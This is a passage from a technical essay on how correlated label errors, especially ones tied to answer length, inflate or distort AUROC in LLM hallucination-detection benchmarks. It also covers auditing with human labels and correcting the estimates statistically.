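For a detector with fixed yes/no outputs, randomly flipping labels should change an accuracy of c to 0.7c + 0.15. This formula gives 0.674, 0.667 and 0.653 for the three prompted models, all within about 0.01 of the measured accuracies. The accuracies of SelfCheckGPT and the fine-tuned model fell much further. Both detectors return scores, and the cut-off was chosen to maximise F1. If it was chosen again for the flipped labels, the detectors' yes/no outputs changed along with the labels, which could explain the extra loss.

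Either way, SelfCheckGPT went from first to last on accuracy, and the fine-tuned model from last to first on F1. The labels were flipped at random, so a guarantee about the order of AUROCs doesn't extend to every score. Menon and colleagues show that among weighted sums of a detector's two error rates, only those with equal weights have a fixed linear relation between their values on clean and corrupted labels. AUROC has this property too because it is an average of these equally weighted sums over many cut-offs.

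### Why a perfect detector cannot score 1

A perfect detector scores all 400 hallucinated answers in the first batch above all 600 correct ones. But 120 of the correct answers carry the label "hallucinated", and the benchmark penalises the detector for scoring them low. Setting A to 1 in the formula gives the highest AUROC that any detector can expect:

1 − (a + b)/2

This ceiling is 0.84 in the first batch and 0.66 in the second. A detector that scores 0.66 on the second batch looks mediocre, though it may have made no mistakes.

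A score well above the ceiling is a sign that the errors aren't independent. In *The Illusion of Progress*, the word-overlap formula accepted 7.8% of Mistral-7B's answers to NQ-Open as correct, while GPT-4o-mini accepted 39.0%. If GPT-4o-mini's share is about right, the formula wrongly labelled at least 31.2% of all answers as hallucinated, so *a* is at least 0.34 and the ceiling is at most 0.83. Yet the detector eRank scored 0.925 with those labels. Independent errors would allow that score only if GPT-4o-mini had accepted nearly twice as many answers as it should have, but in the human study it erred mainly by rejecting correct answers. The formula's errors were therefore almost certainly related to eRank's scores.

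## When labels and detectors share a bias

Answer length is the most likely link between the formula's errors and eRank's scores. The formula rejects long answers even when they are correct, and eRank tends to be higher for long answers. A constructed example shows how much such a link can distort a benchmark.

Take 1,000 answers, of which 600 are correct and 400 are hallucinated. Half of each group is long. The labeller makes only one kind of error, which is to mark the 300 long correct answers as hallucinated:

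| | Long | Short |
|---|---|---|
| **Labelled hallucinated** | 200 hallucinated, 300 correct | 200 hallucinated |
| **Labelled correct** | none | 300 correct |

Suppose a detector uses only length, giving every long answer the same high score and every short answer the same low one. Its true AUROC is 0.5, because long answers are equally common among the truly correct and the truly hallucinated ones. But the benchmark compares each of the 700 answers labelled hallucinated (top row) with each of the 300 labelled correct (bottom row), for 210,000 pairs. In 150,000 of them (500 × 300), the answer labelled hallucinated is long and the other is short, so the detector ranks the pair correctly. In the other 60,000, both answers are short, and each tie counts as half a correct pair. The measured AUROC is therefore 180,000/210,000, or 0.857.

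A perfect detector correctly orders all 120,000 pairs (400 × 300) that include a truly hallucinated answer. If it orders the correct answers at random, it also gets half of the 90,000 pairs in which both answers are correct. That comes to 165,000/210,000, or 0.786, so the perfect detector ranks below the one that uses no information about whether answers are true.

The perfect detector's score also depends on how it happens to order the correct answers, which should not matter at all:

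| Detector | True AUROC | Measured AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Length only | 0.5 | 0.857 |
| Perfect, long correct answers above short ones | 1 | 1 |
| Perfect, correct answers in random order | 1 | 0.786 |
| Perfect, short correct answers above long ones | 1 | 0.571 |

A larger benchmark would reproduce these numbers more exactly, so collecting more answers doesn't help.

### The argument in general

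Santilli and colleagues prove that any feature that affects both the labeller's errors and the detector's scores can distort AUROC in this way. Write s for the detector's score, y for an answer's true label and ŷ for the label it gets in the benchmark, with 1 for hallucinated and 0 for correct. For an answer i labelled hallucinated and an answer j labelled correct,

measured AUROC = P(sᵢ > sⱼ | ŷᵢ = 1, ŷⱼ = 0)

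The true labels divide these pairs into the four kinds used for independent errors. Adding them up gives

measured AUROC = Σ P(sᵢ > sⱼ | ŷᵢ = 1, ŷⱼ = 0, yᵢ = p, yⱼ = q) × P(yᵢ = p | ŷᵢ = 1) × P(yⱼ = q | ŷⱼ = 0)

where p and q each take the values 0 and 1. If the errors are independent of the scores, the assigned labels add no information about the scores once the true labels are known. They then drop out of the first probability, which leaves the earlier formula. With a shared bias they have to stay in, and the first probability can take a different value for every detector.

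In the constructed case only two of the four kinds of pair occur:

| Labelled hallucinated / labelled correct | Share of pairs | Length detector, if errors were independent | Length detector, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| hallucinated / correct | 57.1% | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| correct / correct | 42.9% | 0.5 | 1 |

In the first row both labels are right, yet the length detector still does much better than chance. This is because the labeller has marked every long correct answer as hallucinated, so the hallucinated answers in this row are compared only with short correct ones. A shared bias therefore distorts even the comparisons between correctly labelled answers.

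Ielanskyi and colleagues also have a formula for label errors that depend on the answer, but it counts every pair with exactly one wrong label as half. The length detector ranks all 90,000 of those pairs in the order their labels imply, so the formula would give it too low a score, at most about 0.64.

If the labeller tends to accept answers that the detector is confident about, the measured AUROC is higher than it would be with independent errors, but it can still be below the true AUROC because independent errors lower the score. Santilli and colleagues say that it is higher than the true AUROC, but their inequalities show only that it is higher than with independent errors. For example, if the perfect detector puts a long correct answer above a short one 60% of the time, its measured AUROC rises from 0.786 to 0.829, while its true AUROC is still 1.

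Neither the labeller nor the detector uses the other's output, so any link between the labels and the detector's scores must come from the question or the answer. Besides length, Santilli and colleagues suggest uncommon words as a possible cause, since these can make a model less certain and reduce the answer's overlap with the reference.

### Why detectors respond to length

The simplest probability-based detector multiplies the probabilities that the model gave to each token of its answer and treats a low product as a sign of hallucination. Each factor is below 1, so the product shrinks as the answer grows. If every token has a probability of 0.9, an answer of 5 tokens gets 0.59 and an answer of 20 tokens gets 0.12.

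Naive entropy uses these products, as does the original form of semantic entropy, which adds up the products of the answers in each group. A length-normalised version first adjusts each product for the number of tokens. Perplexity makes a similar adjustment by averaging over the tokens, but it can still vary with length. A long sentence contains many words that are easy to predict, such as "was" and "the", and these can lower its perplexity.

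Detectors based on hidden states can depend on length for other reasons. If eRank is computed from a matrix with one row per token, it can't exceed the number of tokens, so a three-token answer scores at most 3. EigenScore, the detector from *INSIDE*, measures how much hidden states vary across several answers to the same question. Those states probably have more room to differ when the answers are longer.

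*The Illusion of Progress* reports these correlations between scores and answer length, where 1 is a perfect linear relation and 0 is none:

| Detector | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|
| EigenScore | 0.826 | 0.894 |
| eRank | 0.763 | 0.803 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.436 | 0.631 |
| Perplexity | 0.841 | −0.423 |
| Length-normalised entropy | 0.305 | −0.753 |
| LogDet, another hidden-state measure | −0.185 | 0.311 |

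EigenScore and eRank rise with answer length for both models. Three other detectors' scores rise with length for one model and fall for the other, so the direction of a detector's length bias may change between experiments.

A correlation with length can be legitimate, because hallucinated answers may really be longer. For example, a model that starts with a false claim may add more false claims to support it. The correlation becomes a problem when the labeller's errors also depend on length.

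### The same detectors under two labellers

*The Illusion of Progress* tested six detectors on answers by Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B to questions from NQ-Open, SQuAD and TriviaQA. For each question, each model gave one answer at a low temperature for the labellers to judge, and ten more at a higher temperature for the detectors that compare several answers. The paper also tested three baselines that use only length: the length of the judged answer, the mean length of the ten samples and the standard deviation of their lengths.

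The table gives each method's mean AUROC over the three datasets when the prompt contained no examples. The ROUGE-L threshold was 0.3, and the grader was GPT-4o-mini.

| Method | Llama, ROUGE-L | Llama, grader | Mistral, ROUGE-L | Mistral, grader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.751 | 0.760 | 0.782 | 0.712 |
| Perplexity | 0.715 | 0.725 | 0.737 | 0.570 |
| Length-normalised entropy | 0.547 | 0.617 | 0.679 | 0.633 |
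| EigenScore | 0.763 | 0.686 | 0.817 | 0.656 |
| eRank | 0.765 | 0.638 | 0.765 | 0.611 |
| LogDet | 0.545 | 0.520 | 0.678 | 0.544 |
| Answer length | 0.790 | 0.643 | 0.908 | 0.644 |
| Mean length of samples | 0.780 | 0.680 | 0.864 | 0.645 |
| Spread of sample lengths | 0.711 | 0.675 | 0.556 | 0.530 |

With ROUGE-L labels, answer length is the best method for both models. For Mistral, it averages 0.908 and ranks first on each of the three datasets. With the grader's labels, its average for Mistral falls to 0.644, and semantic entropy is the best method for both models.

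Mistral's answers to NQ-Open show why detectors can score highly against ROUGE-L labels. ROUGE-L accepted only 7.8% of the answers, while the grader accepted 39.0%. The 280 or so answers that ROUGE-L accepted are nearly all very short, because ROUGE-L penalizes longer answers. To score well, a detector only has to separate them from 3,300 longer ones, which answer length does with an AUROC of 0.934.

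Labelling with ROUGE-L doesn't raise every detector's AUROC. On Llama's answers to TriviaQA, semantic entropy has an AUROC of 0.769 with ROUGE-L and 0.832 with the grader, and perplexity has 0.733 and 0.789. One would expect this if most of the label errors in that set were unrelated to these detectors' scores. The correlations with length don't predict every gap either. For Llama, perplexity has the highest correlation of any detector, yet its mean AUROC is almost the same with both labellers.

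### Shorter answers and repeated answers

When the prompt included five examples with short answers, most of the differences shrank. The table shows how much higher each mean AUROC was with ROUGE-L than with the grader:

| Method | Llama, no examples | Llama, examples | Mistral, no examples | Mistral, examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer length | 0.147 | 0.021 | 0.264 | 0.172 |
| EigenScore | 0.077 | 0.015 | 0.161 | 0.066 |
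| eRank | 0.127 | 0.029 | 0.154 | 0.133 |
| Semantic entropy | −0.009 | −0.031 | 0.070 | 0.018 |

Llama seems to have copied the short format well. On NQ-Open, ROUGE-L then accepted 28.1% of its answers and the grader accepted 29.2%. Mistral kept writing longer answers, and ROUGE-L still rejected many that the grader accepted (ROUGE-L accepted 20.9% and the grader 35.8%), so Mistral's gaps remain large. The model, detectors and questions were the same with both prompts, so this is good evidence that answer format causes much of the inflation.

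*The Illusion of Progress* also changed the length directly, by repeating the sentences in Mistral's answers. Repetition adds no information, but AUROC rose every time:

| Dataset | No repetition | 1 | 2 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NQ-Open | 0.852 | 0.935 | 0.955 | 0.964 |
| SQuAD | 0.842 | 0.894 | 0.909 | 0.948 |
| TriviaQA | 0.843 | 0.901 | 0.907 | 0.919 |

The length limit for ROUGE-L may explain this. With a one-word reference and a threshold of 0.3, an answer that contains the reference passes if it has at most five tokens. If every answer is written twice, only those that were originally one or two tokens long pass, and with five copies only one-token answers do. The group labelled correct therefore shrinks to the shortest answers, which a length-sensitive detector can pick out most easily.

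The table doesn't name the detector, which makes the experiment less informative. The starting values for NQ-Open and TriviaQA match those of perplexity, but the one for SQuAD does not. The table also lacks corresponding results with the grader's labels, which would show how much of the rise came from the labels and how much from changes in the detector's scores.

### The 45.9% drop

The abstract of *The Illusion of Progress* reports that detectors lose up to 45.9% of their performance under human-aligned labels. The figure comes from perplexity on Mistral's NQ-Open answers, where AUROC fell from 0.852 to 0.584. This drop of 0.268 is 45.9% of the lower value, but a drop is normally measured as a share of the starting value, which would make it 31%.

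The paper uses both conventions, reporting eRank's mean drop on Llama's answers as 20.2% in one table and 16.7% in another. Neither percentage suits AUROC very well, since a detector no better than chance already scores 0.5. Measured from 0.5, perplexity's lead fell from 0.352 to 0.084, a loss of about three-quarters.

Perplexity may also have been used in the wrong direction, which would be more serious. A detector needs a direction, such as "high perplexity means hallucinated", and the researcher has to choose it before looking at the labels. A detector used in the wrong direction gets an AUROC below 0.5. Reversing it then turns an AUROC of 0.2 into 0.8, but the researcher has used the labels to help build the detector.

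None of the 216 AUROCs in the paper's two full tables is below 0.5, although twelve lie between 0.50 and 0.52. Detectors that close to chance should sometimes score just below 0.5.

The correlations with length suggest the same thing. For Mistral, perplexity falls as answers get longer, while ROUGE-L labels long answers as hallucinated. High perplexity should then go with the label "correct", which would give an AUROC well below 0.5 if high perplexity is treated, as usual, as a sign of hallucination. According to the paper, low eRank values suggest hallucination, but eRank rises with length, so an AUROC of 0.925 with ROUGE-L labels makes sense only if high values count as hallucinated.

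The areas under the precision-recall curve provide a further check. ROUGE-L labelled 92.2% of Mistral's NQ-Open answers hallucinated. Even the worst possible detector, which ranks every answer labelled correct above every one labelled hallucinated, would have an area of about 0.78 for finding hallucinated answers. The paper reports 0.664 for perplexity and 0.658 for eRank. These values are too low to be areas for finding hallucinated answers, so the tables don't treat all detectors alike.

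The simplest explanation is that the analysis reversed the direction of any score with an AUROC below 0.5. Perplexity's AUROC in the usual direction would then be 0.148 with ROUGE-L and either 0.584 or 0.416 with the grader, so the headline drop would be a rise. This is a guess without the code, but it is a reason not to rely on the perplexity and eRank figures. The results for answer length, EigenScore and semantic entropy are safer because these scores rise with length for both models, as expected from their high ROUGE-L results.

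### How rankings change across labellers

Santilli and colleagues varied the labeller more widely. They compared eight detectors using labels from seven labellers, including word-overlap scores, embedding scores, AlignScore and a prompted grader. The answers came from Falcon-7B, Qwen2.5-7B and two versions of Mistral-7B.

The ranking of the detectors changed with the labeller, and sequence probability, perplexity and trained classifiers moved the most. Answer length, in tokens or characters, was competitive under the word-overlap and embedding scores but came last under the model-based labellers. The researchers suggest that length may also explain why sequence probability ranked so high in *LM-Polygraph* (Fadeeva, Vashurin and colleagues, 2023), an earlier comparison that used word overlap.

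ROUGE-L recall, AlignScore and the prompted grader gave more stable rankings and agreed best with people. Adding words to an answer can raise its ROUGE-L recall but cannot lower it, so a long wrong answer has more chances to contain the reference by accident. This length bias runs in the opposite direction and would favour detectors that rate long answers as more likely to be correct. Santilli and colleagues describe ROUGE-L recall as independent of answer length, but that is true only of the formula's denominator.

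Since the ranking depends on the labeller, a researcher can pick a labeller that suits a particular detector. Ielanskyi and colleagues tested how much this would help. They recorded how often each method was among the top three across their question-answering experiments, first with an average over several graders and then with whichever labeller favoured the method most:

| Method | Average over graders | Most favourable labeller |
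|---|---|---|
| Lowest token probability in the answer | 12.5% | 50.0% |
| Perplexity | 12.5% | 44.4% |
| Semantic entropy | 12.5% | 33.3% |
| Answer length | 31.2% | 56.2% |
| Semantic entropy, length-normalised | 56.2% | 66.7% |

Choosing the best result from many labellers would make a detector look somewhat better even if the labellers differed only by chance. Still, perplexity goes from rarely ranking in the top three methods to often ranking there, with no change to the detector or the answers. Readers of a paper that reports a single labeller cannot tell whether its authors tried others first.

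### Whether graders solve the problem

A prompted grader avoids ROUGE-L's built-in length penalty, but its errors can still depend on length, for example because a long answer contains more claims to judge. How much these errors help a length detector depends on whether the grader tends to wrongly mark long answers as correct or as hallucinated.

Suppose a grader mislabels 5% of the short answers and 19% of the long ones in the constructed set. If correct and hallucinated answers are equally likely to get a wrong label, the errors largely cancel out and the length detector scores 0.51, close to its true score of 0.5. If the same number of errors are all false positives, it scores 0.57, even though it is no better at detecting hallucinations.

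This is another reason to avoid a faithfulness prompt when the benchmark is supposed to measure factual correctness, since the answers it wrongly rejects for added detail tend to be long. With a factual-correctness prompt the errors are better balanced, though perhaps not for long answers. These are the combined counts for GPT-5-mini, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 with that prompt, from the figures of Valjakka and colleagues:

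| Answers by | False positives | False negatives |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 52 | 52 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 40 | 58 |
| Mistral-7B | 96 | 61 |

Mistral wrote the longest answers and is the only model whose answers produced clearly more false positives than false negatives. Its answers differ in other ways too, so length may not be the reason, but this pattern would make a detector that relies on length look more accurate than it is.

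For the same reason, the 0.644 that answer length scored under GPT-4o-mini's labels is hard to interpret. Part of it may be real, because hallucinated answers may be longer. Part may come from GPT-4o-mini's errors, which in the human study were mostly rejections of correct answers. Refusals may also contribute, because the study counts them as hallucinated and a polite refusal is longer than a one-word answer. Separating these causes would require human labels on a random sample, with refusals counted separately.

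A grader and a detector can share biases other than length. Some detectors ask a language model whether an answer is true. If the same model grades the answers, a false date that it judges to be true will get the label "correct" and a low hallucination score. The benchmark then counts the detector's low score as correct. Santilli and colleagues warn about this but expect the effect to be limited because graders make relatively few errors. They also suggest that vocabulary and writing style could influence both a grader and a detector that relies on a model's stated confidence. These influences would be much harder to notice than the influence of length.

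### A benchmark with realistic label errors

*Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection*, by researchers at Amazon and Carnegie Mellon University, shows how large the effect can be when the labeller and the detector are nearly the same. Its benchmark, TRIVIA+, has 3,224 human-labelled answers based on source documents, with up to six people judging each sentence. The labels measure faithfulness to the document, so the results show how shared errors work but don't give an error rate for trivia answers with short references.

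The benchmark also supplies four sets of faulty labels:

- The first comes from a commercial language model that judged each answer against the document.
- The second copies the judgments of selected annotators wherever they disagreed with the final label.
- The third replaces final labels with dissenting judgments chosen at random from all annotators.
- The fourth flips labels at random.

The researchers set the error rate at 15%, but this can't apply to the first set, where they report that the model's labels were only 74.9% accurate, an error rate of about 25%.

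The table shows each detector's F1 under the human labels and the first three faulty sets. The results for random flips are in the earlier discussion of independent errors.

| Detector | Human labels | Model's labels | Selected annotators | Random dissent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SelfCheckGPT | 0.675 | 0.763 | 0.678 | 0.644 |
| Prompted model | 0.694 | not reported | 0.680 | 0.651 |
| Prompted model with examples | 0.692 | 0.929 | 0.682 | 0.636 |
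| Prompted model, optimised prompt | 0.670 | 0.912 | 0.664 | 0.622 |
| Fine-tuned Mistral-7B | 0.663 | 0.708 | 0.664 | 0.612 |

The plain prompted model has no score under the model's labels, apparently because it produced them. Its accuracy under the human labels is also 74.9%. The next detector in the table, which uses the same prompt with three examples added, agrees with the model's labels on 93.0% of the answers but with the human labels on only 73.8%. If the detector's errors were independent of the errors in the model's labels, the two would agree on about 62% of the answers.

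The model's labels also change which detector ranks first. SelfCheckGPT is slightly ahead of the optimised prompt under human labels, 0.675 to 0.670, but the optimised prompt leads by 0.912 to 0.763 under the model's labels. A reader who saw only the second comparison would conclude that optimising the prompt had produced a far better detector.

The annotators' errors had much less effect. Labels from selected annotators changed each F1 score by at most 0.014, while random dissent lowered it by 0.03 to 0.06. The researchers suggest that people disagree mostly on hard cases, where the detectors would have made mistakes in both directions anyway. Label errors that depend on the answer therefore don't always inflate a score, but they do when the detector tends to make the same errors.

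### Detectors trained on the labels

A detector trained on labels can learn the labeller's bias even if its design has nothing to do with length. In the constructed case, a classifier trained on the faulty labels would learn to flag any answer that is hallucinated or long. If it learns this rule perfectly, its AUROC is 1 against the faulty labels but 0.75 against the true labels, because it gives 300 correct answers the same score as the 400 hallucinated ones.

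Testing the detector on new answers doesn't reveal a bias it shares with its training labels if the same labeller marks those answers. The guarantee for training on labels with independent errors doesn't apply, because the detector that scores best on biased labels can be one that copies the bias.

Santilli and colleagues trained one version of their classifier on labels from a Qwen2.5-72B grader and another on labels from ROUGE-L recall. Both versions take as input the model's hidden state at the last token of the answer. Their relative performance was among the results that changed most when the test labeller changed. Researchers who train a detector should therefore name the labellers for both the training set and the test set.

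On TRIVIA+, faulty training labels did less damage than faulty test labels. The researchers fine-tuned Mistral-7B on each set and tested it on human labels:

| Training labels | F1 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 0.663 | 0.727 |
| Model's labels | 0.643 | 0.701 |
| Selected annotators | 0.638 | 0.698 |
| Random dissent | 0.632 | 0.684 |
| Random flips | 0.631 | 0.732 |

F1 fell by 0.02 to 0.03 in every case. *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* states in its introduction that errors that depend on the answer, unlike random ones, significantly hinder detection. Its results section reports no significant difference between the two, and the table supports this. The model's labels did no more harm than the others, even though more of them were wrong.

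The paper doesn't report what happens when the same faulty labeller supplies both the training and test labels, as is usual in benchmarks without human labels. Even when trained on human labels, Mistral-7B scored higher against the labelling model's test labels (0.708) than against human ones (0.663). Training it on the labelling model's labels would probably widen that gap, because it would learn to imitate the labeller that also produced the test labels.

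Hussain and Kantarcioglu (2026) report results in *PARALLAX* that would fit this explanation. On HaluBench, which they describe as labelled by an automated grader, two classifiers trained on hidden states reached an AUROC of about 0.91. On RAGTruth, which human experts labelled, all the methods they tested scored between 0.43 and 0.57. The two benchmarks also differ in their questions, answers and share of hallucinations, so the labels may not be the cause of the gap. A direct test would be to collect human labels for the HaluBench answers and score the same classifiers against them.

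The same paper has clearer evidence of a shortcut that doesn't involve length. Four of its six datasets put both a correct and a hallucinated answer in the prompt. On one of them, HaluEval, a method that compared only the wording of the answers reached an AUROC of 0.98 without any access to the model. Even if all the labels are correct, a detector trained on such data can learn the wording instead of anything about truth, and then fail on answers that a model wrote without such a prompt.

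## Auditing, correcting and reporting the labels

A few hundred human labels are often enough to estimate the labeller's error rate, to test whether its errors favour a detector, and sometimes to correct the results.

### Choosing the answers to check

A random sample is the simplest choice, but most of the answers in it will be easy to label. Oversampling long answers and answers on which two labellers disagree makes better use of annotators' time. Researchers then weight the results so that each group counts in proportion to its size in the benchmark.

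Checking only the answers on which two labellers disagree gives badly wrong estimates of their error rates. Suppose a benchmark has 10,000 answers, of which 4,000 are hallucinated. Labeller A has a false-positive rate of 20% and a false-negative rate of 10%, as in the earlier batch of 1,000. Labeller B has rates of 5% and 10%, and its errors are unrelated to A's. The two disagree on 2,100 answers, of which 1,380 are correct. A mislabels 1,140 of those 1,380, so its false-positive rate appears to be 83%, and its false-negative rate appears to be 50%. The sample also misses every error that A and B share.

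A better plan is to read one in ten of the disagreements and one in twenty of the other answers:

| | A and B disagree | A and B agree |
|---|---|---|
| Answers in the benchmark | 2,100 | 7,900 |
| Answers in the sample | 210 | 395 |
| Weight of each answer | 10 | 20 |
| Correct answers in the sample | 138 | 231 |
| A's false positives among them | 114 | 3 |

The weighted false-positive rate is (114 × 10 + 3 × 20) / (138 × 10 + 231 × 20) = 1,200/6,000, or 20%, which equals the true rate. The unweighted rate would be 117/369, or 32%.

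The weights shouldn't be too uneven. If the sample had only 50 answers from the group where A and B agree, each would have a weight of 158, so one false positive among them would add 158 to the estimated total.

Weighting also can't account for answers that had no chance of being selected. For TRIVIA+, the benchmark in *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection*, the researchers kept only questions on which one model's answer had a ROUGE score below 0.1, because they expected more hallucinations there. They report that detectors' AUROC differed by at most 0.05 between levels of word overlap, which is reassuring but covers only the questions they kept.

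Valjakka and colleagues kept all three models' answers to each sampled question. This makes the models easier to compare, but the three answers share a reference, and a faulty reference can make all three labels wrong. The three answers therefore provide less information than answers to three different questions. To get a confidence interval for the agreement between their annotators, the researchers used the bootstrap, drawing 1,000 new samples of whole questions from their data.

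### Writing the annotation guide

The protocol of Valjakka and colleagues is a good model for factual correctness. It treats the reference as the first source of evidence but not the only one:

1. Read the question.
2. Identify the specific claims in the model's answer, such as names, dates and numbers.
3. Read the reference answers.
4. Check whether the reference contradicts each claim. If the reference doesn't settle a claim, look it up.
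5. Label the answer hallucinated if any claim contradicts the reference or is false.

A guide should also have worked examples of true additions, false additions, refusals and partial answers, since annotators are most likely to apply different rules to these cases.

Santilli and colleagues asked their raters only to judge whether the answer was equivalent to the reference, and told them not to use their own knowledge or do any research. This is simpler and faster, but raters would accept "Paris, founded in 1887" because they couldn't check the date. If these labels were the standard for factual correctness, a grader that caught the false date would appear to be wrong.

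Annotators shouldn't see the automatic labels or the detectors' scores. They should record each claim they look up, which Valjakka and colleagues did not do, and note when the reference answer seems wrong.

Two people should label each answer independently, and the researchers should calculate kappa before anyone discusses the disagreements. For short answers, a third person can then read the evidence and decide. TRIVIA+ used a more elaborate rule in its first round. Two annotators labelled each sentence, and if they disagreed, two more joined. If fewer than three of the four agreed, another two labelled it.

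Two annotators can agree on a wrong label. After training, individual TRIVIA+ annotators were right about 77% of the time, and pairs who agreed were right 89% of the time. If their mistakes were independent, agreeing pairs would have been right at least 92% of the time, so the annotators probably shared some mistakes. For the second round, the researchers removed several weak annotators using the Dawid–Skene model, which estimates each person's error rates from the pattern of agreement, without needing the true labels.

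### How many answers to label

For a simple random sample, the number of answers needed to estimate an error rate r to within a margin d, with 95% confidence, is about

n = 1.96² × r(1 − r) / d²

For a false-positive rate of 20% and a margin of 5 percentage points, this gives 3.84 × 0.16 / 0.0025, or 246 answers. All 246 must be truly correct, because the false-positive rate is a share of the correct answers. If 40% of the answers in the benchmark are hallucinated, finding 246 correct ones takes a sample of about 410.

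A false-negative rate of 10% needs 139 hallucinated answers for the same margin. The total therefore depends on how common hallucinations are:

| Truly hallucinated | Sample for the false-positive rate | Sample for the false-negative rate |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 410 | 348 |
| 10% | 274 | 1,390 |

A second labeller can reduce the larger number, because many of the hallucinations that the first one missed will be among the disagreements.

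The formula doesn't apply directly to weighted samples or to samples with several answers per question. For these, the bootstrap can resample questions within each group and recalculate the rates.

It also works poorly when there are few errors. GPT-5.4 with the faithfulness prompt missed none of Mistral-7B's 153 hallucinated answers, but that doesn't prove its false-negative rate is zero. When a sample of n answers contains no errors, the 95% upper limit on the error rate is roughly 3/n, or about 2% here. The Wilson interval, which most statistical software includes, is a good choice for small counts.

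### Testing for a shared bias

Auditors can also use the human labels to check whether the labeller's errors are related to a detector's scores. They can split the truly correct answers in the sample into those the labeller marked wrongly and those it marked rightly, then calculate how often the detector scores an answer from the first group higher than one from the second. This is an AUROC for predicting label errors, and it should be about 0.5 if the errors are independent of the scores. They should run the same test on the truly hallucinated answers, and with answer length in place of the detector's score.

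In the constructed example where the labeller rejected every long correct answer, length would score a perfect 1 on this test if it were run on only the correct answers.

A result near 0.5 is only weak evidence of independence. With 246 correct answers, of which 49 have the wrong label, the margin of error is about ±0.09. Suppose the true value is 0.59. In the batch of 1,000 answers, 23.1% of the pairs consist of two correct answers, so those pairs alone would raise the detector's measured AUROC by about 0.02 (0.231 × 0.09), which could reverse a close ranking.

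Every benchmark should also include a detector that uses only answer length. If this baseline does well on the automatic labels but poorly on the human ones, the automatic labels are biased by length. If it does well on both, hallucinated answers may really be longer. As with any detector, researchers should decide before testing whether a higher score, here a longer answer, predicts hallucination or correctness.

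### Correcting the hallucination rate

In the batch of 1,000 answers, the labeller marked 48% as hallucinated when the truth was 40%. Solving the earlier formula for the measured rate, p, gives the true rate, π, from the false-positive rate f and the false-negative rate m:

π = (p − f) / (1 − f − m)

With f = 0.20 and m = 0.10, the estimate is (0.48 − 0.20) / 0.70, or 40%. Rogan and Gladen published this estimator in 1978. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies it to graders and adds a confidence interval that accounts for uncertainty in the error rates. It also proposes a way to allocate the human labels to shorten the interval.

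*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction becomes unstable when the denominator is small. For GPT-5.4 with the faithfulness prompt on Mistral's answers, the denominator is 0.02. If one of the 300 labels changed and the error rates stayed the same, the estimate would move by 16 percentage points.

The same paper points out that error rates measured on one model's answers can, in principle, be reused for another model's if the grader makes mistakes at the same rates on both. The counts of Valjakka and colleagues show that this assumption can fail. With the factual-correctness prompt, GPT-5-mini's false-negative rate was 16% on both Llama-3-8B's and Mistral-7B's answers, but its false-positive rate was 9% on Llama's and 22% on Mistral's. It labelled 53.7% of Mistral's answers hallucinated, while the human annotator labelled 51.0%. Correcting Mistral's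 rate with the error rates from Llama's answers gives 59.3%, which is further from the human figure than the uncorrected rate.

### Combining human and automatic labels

When the human sample comes from the benchmark itself, there is a simpler estimate, which is the share of the sample that people labelled hallucinated. It is unbiased if the sample is random, but it ignores the thousands of answers that only the labeller has read. Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses both:

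estimate = labeller's rate on the unread answers + (human rate − labeller's rate) on the sample

Suppose the labeller marks 48% of the unread answers as hallucinated. On the sample that people read, it marks 46% and they mark 39%. The labeller's rate is therefore 7 points too high, so the corrected estimate for the unread answers is 48 − 7, or 41%. This correction works even if the labeller's errors depend on answer length or anything else, because the sample measures their overall effect directly.

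A later version, PPI++, gives the automatic labels a weight between 0 and 1 that depends on how closely they follow the human ones. The table compares the methods for 410 randomly chosen answers with human labels and another 10,000 without. The answers and the labeller have the same rates as in the batch of 1,000.

| Method | 95% margin, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Human labels alone | 4.7 |
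| Rogan and Gladen's estimator | 5.2 |
| Prediction-powered inference | 3.9 |
| PPI++ | 3.5 |

Rogan and Gladen's estimator does worse than the human labels alone because it uses the sample only to estimate error rates and ignores how many hallucinations people found in it. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives formulas for both approaches, so researchers can make this comparison for their own labeller. Here, PPI++ is about as precise as human labels on 750 answers.

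Adding a grader's labels to human ones helps little when the grader is poor. In *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026), GPT-5.2 judged about 55,000 comparisons between pairs of chatbot answers and agreed with people on 68.34%. If both outcomes are equally common and the grader favours neither, labels of this quality can replace at most about 13% of the human ones. The original form of prediction-powered inference would give a wider confidence interval than human labels alone. To address this, the paper trains a classifier to predict when the grader will agree with people, and uses only the labels for which it predicts agreement.

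Most of these methods assume that researchers fix the sampling plan in advance, as *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) notes. Researchers who look at the first results before choosing which answers to read next need one of the newer extensions.

### Correcting AUROC

If the label errors are independent of a detector's scores, the earlier formula can be reversed:

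true AUROC = 0.5 + (measured AUROC − 0.5) / (1 − a − b)

Here a is the share of wrong labels among answers labelled hallucinated, and b is the share among answers labelled correct. In the batch of 1,000, the correction turns 0.736 back into 0.85. If a + b is less than 1, the correction doesn't change the order of the detectors within a dataset, so it can't repair a wrong ranking.

The formula can also give impossible values when the errors aren't independent. In the constructed example with long and short answers, a is 0.43, b is 0 and the length detector's measured AUROC is 0.857. The formula adjusts this to 1.125, although the true value is 0.5. A milder bias could give a wrong value that looks plausible.

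If there is any sign of a shared bias, it is safer to score the detectors on the human-labelled sample. With 410 answers and a true AUROC of 0.85, the margin of error is about 0.04. That is usually small enough to distinguish the detector from one with an AUROC of 0.75, but often not from one with 0.83.

The idea behind prediction-powered inference can be used here too:

estimate = AUROC with automatic labels on the unread answers + (AUROC with human labels − AUROC with automatic labels) on the sample

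For the length detector, this gives 0.857 + (0.5 − 0.857), or 0.5, apart from sampling error. Bootstrapping can provide a confidence interval. If it is wider than the interval from the human labels alone, the automatic labels aren't helping.

### Using several graders

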